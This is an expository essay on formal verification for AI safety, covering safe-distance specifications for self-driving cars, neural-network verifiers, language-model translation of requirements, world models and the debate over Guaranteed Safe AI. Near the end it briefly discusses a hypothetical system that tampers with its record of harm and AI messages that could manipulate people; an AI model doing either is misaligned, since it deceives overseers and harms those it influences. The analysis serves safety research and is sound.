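Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately leave some crashes out of their specification. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, so they conclude that no one can guarantee the absence of accidents, and aim instead for a car that never causes one. This makes the specification provable, but it covers only crashes the car causes, and a passenger may not care much who caused a crash.

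### No formula defines a pedestrian

Engineers can write a formula for safe distance because they know how to calculate with metres and seconds. It is harder to specify that the car's camera network must report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the picture. The network's report is easy to formalise, but nobody has a formula that is true of exactly those lists of pixel values that show a pedestrian. Such a formula would have to cover a pedestrian in a wheelchair, one in a carnival costume and one half hidden by a van, but exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus.

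The usual substitute is local robustness, which as a formula reads

if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

Here x̂ is a particular picture, f is the network, ‖·‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small limits. The formula has no term for a pedestrian, so a network that fails to detect the person in x̂ and in every similar picture satisfies it.

A network that sorts pictures into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" has to change its answer somewhere, and the pictures on either side of that boundary are nearly identical, so it cannot satisfy a specification that requires robustness around every possible input instead of around chosen pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker version that lets the answer change where the network has little confidence. A network can satisfy this version, but it depends on the network being unsure where its answer should change.

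Another approach is to specify how large errors may be and how often they may occur, then measure them on labelled recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, provided that at least two independent sensing systems can detect every object. The people who label the recordings then decide what counts as a "pedestrian". That is a reasonable way to define the word, but the result is a statistical estimate about those recordings, not a proof about every picture.

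### Metres on the road and numbers in the network

Even where a formula exists, it may not describe the numbers that the network receives. Engineers usually rescale inputs before training, so a position in metres becomes a number between 0 and 1. The specification describes positions on the road in metres, but a network verifier needs a statement about the rescaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two.

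Their example is a car on a straight road, 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's sideways position is off by at most 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road. For this it is enough that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle,

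|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

If the controller outputs y − 2x + δ, then 1.25 is the largest limit on the size of δ that guarantees the car stays on the road. The car's next position is the change in the wind, minus twice the current sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus δ. The first three terms add up to at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 in size, and δ adds less than 1.25, so the car stays short of the road's edge, which is 3 metres from the middle.

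The network, however, receives p = (x + 4)/8 and q = (y + 4)/8. In terms of p and q, the same requirement is that |f(p, q) + 16p − 8q − 4| < 1.25 whenever both are between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Few road engineers would recognise this as a rule about staying on the road, or notice if one of the constants were wrong.

Vehicle is a programming language in which the engineer writes the rule once, in metres, together with the rescaling. A compiler produces one version to guide training, another for a network verifier, and a third for Agda, a proof assistant, where the engineer proves that the rule keeps the car on the road. Daggitt and colleagues point out that without such a tool, people write the specification three times and judge informally that the versions agree.

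This works because the rescaling is a line of arithmetic. For our car's camera, the pixels produced by a gap of 30 metres also depend on the lens, the light and the paint on the other car. Vehicle can express rules about images, but someone would still have to supply a formula for calculating the image from the scene on the road.

The property for a network verifier to check is usually written in a VNN-LIB file. The file describes a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists, so anyone writing the file by hand has to negate the property. For example, to prove that the small handwritten controller from the beginning brakes at 3 m/s² or harder for gaps between 20 and 30 metres, the file has to describe a gap in that range at which the controller brakes less hard. The first version of the format was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for an image network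 that can be stated in one line but takes a couple of thousand lines in the format.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists more serious faults in the old version. It had no official grammar, so different tools accepted slightly different files. A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. It could not state whether the numbers were exact or rounded, which was the difference between the true and the false claim about SoftSign. The old version also had no formal semantics, so no rule determined which mathematical question a file expressed.

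The new version has a grammar, number types and a formal semantics, all of which its designers have checked for consistency in Agda. A specification file can also refer to several networks. For our car, this means we can ask about the perception network and the controller together, without first merging them into a single network file that the car never runs. Ladner and colleagues report that all the benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 verification competition were in the new format, and that the tools could read most of them.

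Networks come in the ONNX format, whose documentation describes many operations only in words. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset precisely, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define the meaning of a VNN-LIB file relative to whatever meaning someone assigns to the network file. This lets the standard remain valid when ONNX changes, but it leaves others to define what the network file means.

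### Translation by language models

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate English into it. In one often-quoted result, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on a benchmark had the right meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification "the bottleneck" because of this result.

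Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower one is for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which was given no examples. The higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model that the researchers had trained on the task. The models translated descriptions of puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, into PDDL, a language for planning problems. The task did not involve safety properties. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its problems had a solution, but most were not the problems described. Some of the errors were in form. For example, the models often added object types that these puzzles do not use.

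Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested several on the same benchmark:

| Model | Right meaning at the first attempt, no example | With one example and up to two rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% |

Each run used about 60 problems, while the original test set had nearly 16,000, so the comparison with 2024 is rough. The sample does not seem to have been especially easy, though, because the small model did badly on it. The benchmark has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen parts of it in training. Still, the range from 24.8% to 34.2% no longer describes what good models can do on this task.

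It is less clear how well language models translate rules about time and quantities, which a car needs. On planning problems with durations and numbers, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference answer in only 6.7% to 25% of cases. But the test rejected answers that were worded differently but meant the same thing. On the block puzzles and similar problems, without an example, Opus 4.7 ended with the right meaning in every case but matched the reference in only 76.7%. The true success rate with durations and numbers is therefore probably higher than 25%, but nobody has measured it.

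For temporal logic, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got the meaning right in 8.3% of cases, or 14.7% after seeing five examples. Most often, GPT-4o went wrong by using names for facts that the system did not have. For example, a rule might mention *tailgating* when the car only defines *too_close*. These results are for an old model too. *ReasonSTL* (2026) adds that most of this research concerns plain true-or-false facts and so avoids units and thresholds. A rule such as "keep well back in the wet" needs both a unit of distance and a threshold.

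Schön and colleagues have a small model answer fixed questions about the instruction instead of writing a formula. For example, the model answers whether there is a place the robot must avoid and which one. An ordinary program then assembles the formula from the answers. The result is always valid, and the model is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. However, the program can only produce formulas that its designers foresaw. Schön and colleagues also offer a slower version that builds nested formulas symbol by symbol.

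All these success rates depend on an existing reference answer. An engineer with a new requirement does not have one, because the reference answer would be the translation they need.

### Checking the formula against what people meant

In *Intent Formalization*, an article on turning what people want from software into specifications, Lahiri (2026) writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user." An oracle is something that gives the right answer. People's intentions are rarely precise enough to compare directly with a formula, but people can test the formula in several ways.

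A good first test is to look for systems that satisfy the formula without doing anything useful. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies the requirement never to come within 2 metres of the car in front. Lahiri describes a language model that had to specify a program for finding the elements two lists have in common. It wrote that every element of the result must be in both lists, and that the result must have no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every shared element to be in the result.

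Formulas of the form "if A, then B" need extra care because they are true whenever A is false. Suppose the rule is "if the measured gap is below 40.4 metres, the car brakes", and the car has the perception network from earlier that reports 50 metres for every picture. The measured gap is never below 40.4 metres, so the car satisfies the rule even if it crashes without braking. Logicians call such a formula vacuously true. To catch this, one can use the verifier to check whether A can ever happen in the system. The assumptions about the surroundings need a similar check, because if they contradict each other, no situation satisfies them all and the verifier can prove anything.

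Another test is to break the system on purpose and check whether it still meets the specification. The engineers might double the car's reaction time, reverse the brake command, or freeze the camera picture. If the car still passes, either the fault is harmless or the specification allows unsafe behavior. Freezing the picture would show that the rule above should refer to the true gap, not the measured one.

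Lahiri describes an automatic way to check a program's specification. It takes examples of correct inputs and outputs, alters the outputs, and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. The specification must also accept the original outputs. No one has to write the program first. In one evaluation, these checks found three specifications that human reviewers had rated wrongly, and two more with copying errors. The count depends on which alterations one tries, and mistakes that nobody thought of remain untested.

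It also helps to show people concrete cases, which are easier to judge than formulas. Suppose a van cuts in 15 metres ahead of our car at 20 m/s. Under the rule "the gap is never below the safe distance", our car is in violation even though the van caused the unsafe gap. Under "if the gap becomes unsafe, the car responds properly", our car complies as long as it brakes in time. An engineer can say which verdict is right without knowing temporal logic.

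TiCoder, a tool from Lahiri's group, is built on this idea. It has a language model write several versions of a program, finds an input on which they differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is correct. In a small study of 15 professional developers working with short programs, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For temporal logic, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers two similar aids: a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and a program that draws the formula as a timeline.

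Using a second language model to judge whether a translation is faithful is risky. Rosa and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini check whether translated problems matched their descriptions, then reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, about as many as if the verdicts had been coin tosses. A stronger model would presumably do better, but it may misunderstand a description in the same way as the model that translated it.

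### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Checking cannot determine the right value for p, or the hardest braking our car should be designed to handle. Setting these values means deciding how much danger people should accept, and in return for what.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and propose a rate of one per billion hours for self-driving cars. For someone who drives an hour a day for 60 years, the proposed rate would lower the chance of being in a fatal accident from 1 in 46 to 1 in 46,000. They argue that society is unlikely to tolerate machines that kill as often as people do. They support the figure by analogy with airbags and aircraft, but give no evidence about what the public wants.

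The braking limit B involves a similar choice. Assuming that the car in front could stop dead raises the safe distance at 20 m/s from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. If all cars are 5 metres long and keep exactly the safe distance, a lane then carries about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. A higher B protects people from unusually hard braking but slows traffic for everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, and allow for different ones on wet or icy roads.

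Leaving this to regulators seems right, particularly as the company that proposed the rules also sells the systems that would have to follow them. The form of the rules also involves value judgments. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that they allow assertive driving but not aggressive driving, and that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Writing the rules as formulas helps by making the disputed choices visible. People can argue about whether B should be 8 or 10 more easily than about what "drive carefully" requires.

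### How AI companies' model specifications differ

AI companies also publish documents, called specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. These documents are written in ordinary language and are not specifications in the mathematical sense. Companies use them to train models and to judge the results. For example, Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of principles. Dantas and colleagues observe that such principles have no formal semantics, that two of them may conflict, and that nobody can prove a model complies with any of them.

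A formal specification defines, before the system runs, which of its possible behaviours are acceptable. An instruction like "Avoid helping people cause serious harm" doesn't do this, because someone, often the model itself, has to judge each case. A sensible reader can apply the instruction to situations its writers never imagined, whereas a formula covers only what its writers put into it. But the evidence that a model follows plain-language instructions can only come from tests and samples of its behaviour.

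Some sentences in these documents could become formulas. "Never make a payment before the user has confirmed it" is a temporal rule like the one about the parking lot, and a program can check it if payments and confirmations are both recorded. If the model decides for itself what counts as a confirmation, the check is only as reliable as the model's judgement.

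## Modelling the environment the guarantee depends on

A proof of the 2-metre rule assumes that its world model, the description of the cars, the road and the camera, is true. If the model rules out too few possibilities, it may be impossible to prove anything useful from it, but ruling out too many may make the model false.

### Kinds of world model

A worst-case model sets limits and allows anything within them. In ours, the car ahead may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s², as often as its driver likes. The model needs no statistics and supports the strongest kind of conclusion, that the gap stays at or above 2 metres for every permitted pattern of braking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. They doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, but engineers can specify a set of things each person might do and have the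 verifier check them all.

A hybrid automaton describes both a car's continuous motion and its software's abrupt switches between modes. Our car might have four modes: following, reacting, braking and stopped. Differential equations govern the motion within each mode. In braking mode, for example, the speed falls by at least 4 m/s every second, and the gap changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two cars' speeds. The automaton also specifies when the mode changes, such as from reacting to braking after 0.5 seconds. A proof about a hybrid automaton covers every instant, including those between the time steps of a discrete model. But no algorithm can settle every safety question about hybrid automata, so verification tools rely on human help or approximations.

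Neither model, as described here, contains probabilities, so neither can support a claim like "at most 1 trip in 10,000 ends in a crash". The usual choice for such claims is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities can depend only on the current state and action, so if drivers brake more erratically after being tailgated for a minute, the state has to record how long they have been tailgated.

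Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a crash that any controller can achieve from state s. V is 1 in a crash and 0 at the end of a safe trip. Everywhere else,

V(s) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. A program can set the unknown values to zero and apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. To check one particular controller, it uses that controller's action instead of the minimum.

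This calculation needs exact probabilities, which people rarely have. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey models in which the probabilities only have to lie within known ranges. They describe the calculation as a game against an opponent called nature, which picks the worst probabilities that the ranges allow:

V(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

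The ranges can change which action is best. Suppose the car ahead brakes sharply, and we estimate that gentle braking leads to a crash 2% of the time and hard braking 1%. These estimates favour hard braking. But if we have little data on hard braking, its range might be 0.1% to 4%, while the range for gentle braking is 1.5% to 2.5%. Gentle braking is then better in the worst case, with a crash rate of 2.5% rather than 4%.

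The calculated risk also depends on whether nature's choices must be consistent. Suppose a trip includes one sudden stop and one stretch towards a low sun. The stop causes a crash with probability 1% in dry weather and 3% in wet weather, and the sun causes one with probability 3% in dry weather and 1% in wet weather. If the weather stays the same for the whole trip, the risk is 4.0% in wet or dry weather. If nature can choose wet weather for the stop and dry weather for the sun, the risk is 5.9%. Suilen and colleagues call a set of probabilities "rectangular" if nature can make each choice separately like this. Rectangular sets are usually much easier to compute with and still give a valid upper bound, but they allow trips that cannot happen.

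### Looser models are safer to assume but prove less

The same trade-off arises with the camera. At 20 m/s, our car needs a gap of 42.4 metres to be sure of keeping the 2-metre rule. If the world model allows for an error of up to 1 metre in the measured gap, the car has to respond whenever it measures less than 43.4 metres. If the model allows for up to 10 metres, the assumption is much more likely to be true, but the car has to respond at 52.4 metres and will brake unnecessarily more often. If the model allows for any error, however large, the assumption is certainly true, but there is no speed at which anyone can use it to prove that a car relying on this camera is safe.

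Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows their full scale, and the right-hand column applies the levels to the car.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on recorded trips |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates traffic |
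| 2 | A learned program that proposes cause-and-effect models, which people test by whether it gives enough weight to models they wrote | A program that proposes models of driver behaviour and gives weight to published ones |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | An audited model of braking |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A tyre model derived from the physics of rubber and asphalt |
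| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | "The software never commands full brake and full throttle together" |

At level 4, a sound simplification may lose detail, but it must allow everything the underlying laws allow. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for this in ordinary conditions, and that the main obstacle is the amount of computation. They add that even perfect laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physics alone.

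### One error in a million frames

Suppose the camera's measurement is within 1 metre of the true gap in almost every frame, and the probability of a larger error is at most one in a million per frame. This sounds reliable. But at 10 frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the risk of at least one larger error in an hour is at most

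36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

This is a limit on how often the proof's assumption fails. The car may well survive a single bad frame, but the proof no longer rules out a crash in that hour.

To keep the hourly risk below one in a billion, the rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for fatal accidents, the limit per frame would have to be 10⁻⁹ / 36,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Testing cannot establish a rate this low. Even if every frame were an independent test, engineers would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ frames without a single large error to reach 95% confidence. That is three billion hours of driving, which would take a fleet of 10,000 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Engineers would also need to know the true gap in every frame, and they would have to restart the count after any change to the network.

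The 3.6% limit holds even though frames from the same trip are not independent, because adding up probabilities doesn't require independence. If errors always come in runs of 100 frames, say because of ten seconds of glare, the same error rate per frame gives at most a 0.036% risk of any error in an hour. But ten seconds of wrong measurements are much more dangerous than one bad frame.

Suppose a crash takes fourteen consecutive errors, as in the tracking program described earlier, and the error rate is one in a million per frame. If errors are independent, the probability that a given run of fourteen frames is all wrong is 10⁻⁸⁴. If one error guarantees the next thirteen, it is about one in a million. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which is closer to the truth.

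An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in some conditions. If one frame in a thousand is foggy and all the errors occur in fog, an overall rate of one in a million means one error per thousand foggy frames. At 36,000 frames an hour, a driver who spends an hour in fog should then expect 36 errors. Correlation between frames also weakens the test evidence, because an hour of sunny driving provides 36,000 frames but little information about fog.

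Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule for world models in general. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a controller proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 96.5% for our camera. This requires ε to bound the chance of error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the lower bound is 1 − nε, or 96.4% here. Either bound is useful only if there is a reason to believe the value of ε.

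### Dickson's objections

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that these difficulties rule out strong guarantees against the AI dangers people worry about most. Proofs apply to symbols, he writes, and the physical world is not a system of symbols. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof covered only bugs in the code, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer.

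Dickson also objects that biology and society have no complete set of rules. He argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Society is no easier to model, because a chatbot's answer may end up in a private email or a political speech, and the modeller doesn't know whose mind to include.

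Dickson also points out that a model needs data about the initial state of the world. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. He concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

### How well the replies hold up

Ammann, who now directs the Safeguarded AI programme, answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that a model is never a perfect copy of the world, but argues that it doesn't have to be. For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. A conservative model, which uses bounds like this one, also needs less data about the initial conditions because it can start from a range of values.

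This reply works for the car because the proof covers every starting gap of at least 42.4 metres, so nobody needs to know the exact gap. It works less well where small differences grow. If an uncertainty of 1 centimetre doubles every second, it exceeds 10 metres after ten seconds, and a model that accounts for it soon permits almost any outcome. Dickson's point about short periods is therefore right for such systems.

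Ammann also applies the idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. This would require modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane, which is a good answer to the claim that one must simulate a whole body. Because the check is conservative, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It is also sound only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses, for instance, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a list of proteins alone would miss them. The check would also miss genetic sequences that cause harm without infecting human cells, such as a gene for a toxin that bacteria could produce.

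Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework paper, offers a narrower solution in a comment on Ammann's article. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on an approved list. The proof would then only have to show that nobody can get around the list, which is much more realistic, but a biosafety board would still have to judge which sequences are safe without a proof.

Ammann's more general reply is to restrict the domain, as Dalrymple's criteria for early applications already do. She would use the approach for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, which largely concedes Dickson's objection about society. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the framework paper, complains in the comments that advocates cite well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but general AI when they argue for the work's importance. He calls the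 agenda "vaporware" and finds it laughable to claim that sound conservative models can be tight enough to be useful. That dismissal goes too far, since the safe-distance formula rests on such a model and gives a distance at which people can drive. But his complaint about the mismatch is fair, because securing a power grid would be valuable but would not show how to make a general-purpose system safe.

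Another commenter asks what a conservative model of human psychology would look like. Someone suggests assuming that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate a person, and keeping the AI's messages below that length. This is the right kind of assumption, but nobody knows a safe value of N, and a value small enough to be safe might allow only a few yes-or-no answers.

A further reply is that every guarantee is relative to its model. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the framework promises a measurable limit on the risk, not the failure rate of zero that Dickson suggests. Ammann adds that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because people can check whether cars ever brake harder than 8 m/s², but they can't inspect an assumption buried in training data. Explicit assumptions can still be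 false, though. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says of the problem that the framework has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying specific threats directly. The frame calculation supports him, because even with a perfect proof, the result depends on an error rate that no test can confirm.

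Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI would be most dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work, while a verifier has to rule out every plan that might.

### Keeping many candidate models

If nobody knows which model is right, one option is to keep several and act on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, formalize this as a theorem. The reasoning is that if one of the models is right, the true risk can't be higher than the highest risk that any of them predicts.

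In practice some candidates are more plausible than others. Each starts with a weight, its prior probability. As data arrive, a program multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to those data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose our car has three candidates for the state of the road:

| Road | Current weight | Predicted risk of a crash at this gap |
|---|---|---|
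| Dry | 90% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 9% | 0.1% |
| Icy | 1% | 20% |

The weighted average risk is 0.22%. Bengio and colleagues instead consider the candidates from most to least plausible and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own weight. With α = 5%, they keep "dry" and "wet" (9 / 99 is about 9%) but drop "icy". The highest remaining risk is 0.1%, which is below the average and would be far too low on an icy road.

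The theorem therefore requires a small α. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true candidate, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk among the kept candidates is never below the true risk. Suppose "icy" began with a prior of 2% and we want 95% confidence, so δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.1%. With α that small, the rule keeps "icy", the limit rises to 20%, and the car has to slow down.

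This is because data seldom lower the true candidate's weight by much. If the road is icy, the reciprocal of the icy-road candidate's weight does not increase on average, so the weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.1%, which is 5% of its starting value. The rule keeps the candidate as long as its weight stays above that. This holds even if the observations depend on one another, as they do in driving. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a source that doesn't change. Given enough data, it is sufficient to check the candidate with the largest product of weight and predicted risk, but the theorem does not give the amount needed.

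The guarantee requires excessive caution. With a million equally likely candidates, each has a prior of one in a million, and 95% confidence requires α to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸. A far-fetched candidate that predicts disaster can then block a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 1,024 candidates, in which an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. Their safeguard blocked almost every action when α was near zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was near one. At values in between, it did about as well as a safeguard that used the weighted average.

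In another test, explosions were still common when the safeguard knew the true candidate but allowed any action with up to a 10% risk. This is the frame problem again, since taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

All these guarantees require the true model to be among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, objects that checking this amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which was the original problem. The objection is sound and applies even to simple cases. If the candidate values for tyre grip are 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and so on, and the true value is 0.4137, then strictly none of the candidates is true. With independent data, the weight moves to the candidates that best match the observations overall, but these need not be the ones that give crashes the highest probability.

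The theorem also assumes that the program can calculate the weights exactly and that harm is a clear yes-or-no event. Bengio and colleagues consider a system that tampers with the record of harm. Until it does, "harm occurred" and "a record of harm exists" fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both candidates, so the system can avoid the first act of tampering if the true candidate counts tampering as harm.

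Ranges might help with the tyres, since a candidate such as "grip between 0.41 and 0.42" would contain the true value. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026 calls for a modelling language that can express uncertainty both with and without probabilities. However, Bengio and colleagues' theorem applies to candidates with exact probabilities.

### Learning a model and bounding its error

The best-understood way to learn a model with an error guarantee is to estimate its probabilities by counting how often events occur. Suppose engineers want to know how often the car ahead brakes hard in a certain situation. After n independent observations, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than ε to at most 2·exp(−2nε²). An error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence therefore requires about 18,400 observations. If the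 model contains 1,000 such probabilities and the 95% confidence must cover all of them together, each requires about 53,000 observations.

These ranges can go directly into the robust model that Suilen and colleagues describe. With 95% confidence the ranges are right, and if they are, the probability of a crash is at most the calculated value. This is a guarantee about a learned model, but the engineers still have to choose states that capture everything relevant, and the data have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Rare situations are also often the dangerous ones, and seeing one 53,000 times takes a long time.

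Larger learned models can be accurate without any such guarantee. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in a simulation fitted to real data. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Three extra simulated springs modelled this well enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has certified a limit on the spring model's errors, and a proof could not use the model as a premise without one.

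Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as probabilistic programs, which people can read and correct. They expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. They also propose training neural networks to estimate how much weight to give each of many candidate models. These estimates should approach the right values as computing time increases, but if a car has to decide within a tenth of a second, a guarantee requires knowing how far off they are at that point.

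Ammann's thesis considers aiming for consistency instead of correctness in models of climate, epidemics and whole economies. A program could then check, for example, that two parts of an epidemic model use consistent figures for how many people are immune. This would catch real mistakes, but it would miss a wrong figure that both parts share.

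## Verifying a trained network

Unlike traffic or fog, a trained network is completely known, since its file lists every weight. It is hard to verify because its units can combine in so many ways.

### The standard query

The standard query is whether every input in a given set produces an acceptable output. A verifier answers it by finding a counterexample or showing that none exists.

For local robustness, the inputs are all the pictures close to a given one. A picture from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 3,072 numbers, each of which may change slightly. A counterexample is a changed picture for which one of the 99 wrong classes scores higher than the right one. Computing limits on the difference between two scores is more useful than computing limits on each score separately, because the right class can score higher for every input even if the ranges of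 the two scores overlap. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe a tool that does this by adding the subtraction to the network as an extra layer.

The oldest benchmark in the field is a set of 45 small networks that researchers trained to do the job of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five physical measurements, which describe the distance and angles between its own aircraft and an intruder, and their speeds. It scores five advisories (strong left, weak left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict") and issues the one with the lowest score.

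Under property 3 of ten, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The input set is defined by a range for each of the five measurements. A counterexample is a point within those ranges where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so the network advises it. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote this rule. It therefore expresses a requirement that a pilot would recognise.

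### Reluplex, and why the problem is hard

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the verifier that first made ACAS Xu a standard test, in 2017. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how it works:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

For negative x, both units return zero and so does g. From 0 to 0.5, g rises with x, and after that the second unit cancels any further increase, so g stays at 0.5. Suppose we want to prove that g is never above 0.6.

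Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It treats the output of each ReLU unit as a separate unknown and at first ignores the rule that connects it to the unit's input. Let p and q be the two outputs. Reluplex looks for values with p − q at least 0.6, and might start with x = 0, p = 0.6 and q = 0. But p should be zero when x is zero, so Reluplex moves x to 0.6. The second unit should now return 0.1. Setting q to 0.1 forces p up to 0.7, which no longer equals x, so each repair has broken another constraint.

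After several repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0.5, then p = x and q = x − 0.5, so the difference is exactly 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then q is zero and p is at most 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5. The difference never reaches 0.6 in either case, which proves the property. Because Reluplex tries repairs first, many units in a larger network never need a split.

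In the worst case, however, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of units. The Reluplex paper also showed that the problem is NP-complete, by translating a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make all of them true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

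max(0, c − a − b)

returns 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can have one such unit for each condition and subtract all their outputs from 1. Its output then reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

Inputs such as a = b = c = 0.5 also make the unit return zero, so a second output is used to rule out fractional values. It adds up max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) over all the variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if each input is exactly 0 or 1. Deciding whether the first output can reach 1 while the second is zero is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on 3-SAT and on thousands of other problems with no known fast general method.

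This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that people want to verify are often much easier. The ACAS Xu questions originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 of them within a limit of about two minutes each, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Better hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but the method has also changed.

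### From intervals to straight lines

Modern verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes limits on the outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. The simplest version uses intervals. It computes the lower limit of a weighted sum from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the upper limit. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative limit with zero.

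Intervals are exact for the small handwritten controller at gaps between 20 and 30 metres. Both of its units are stable over that range, meaning that each is either always on or always off.

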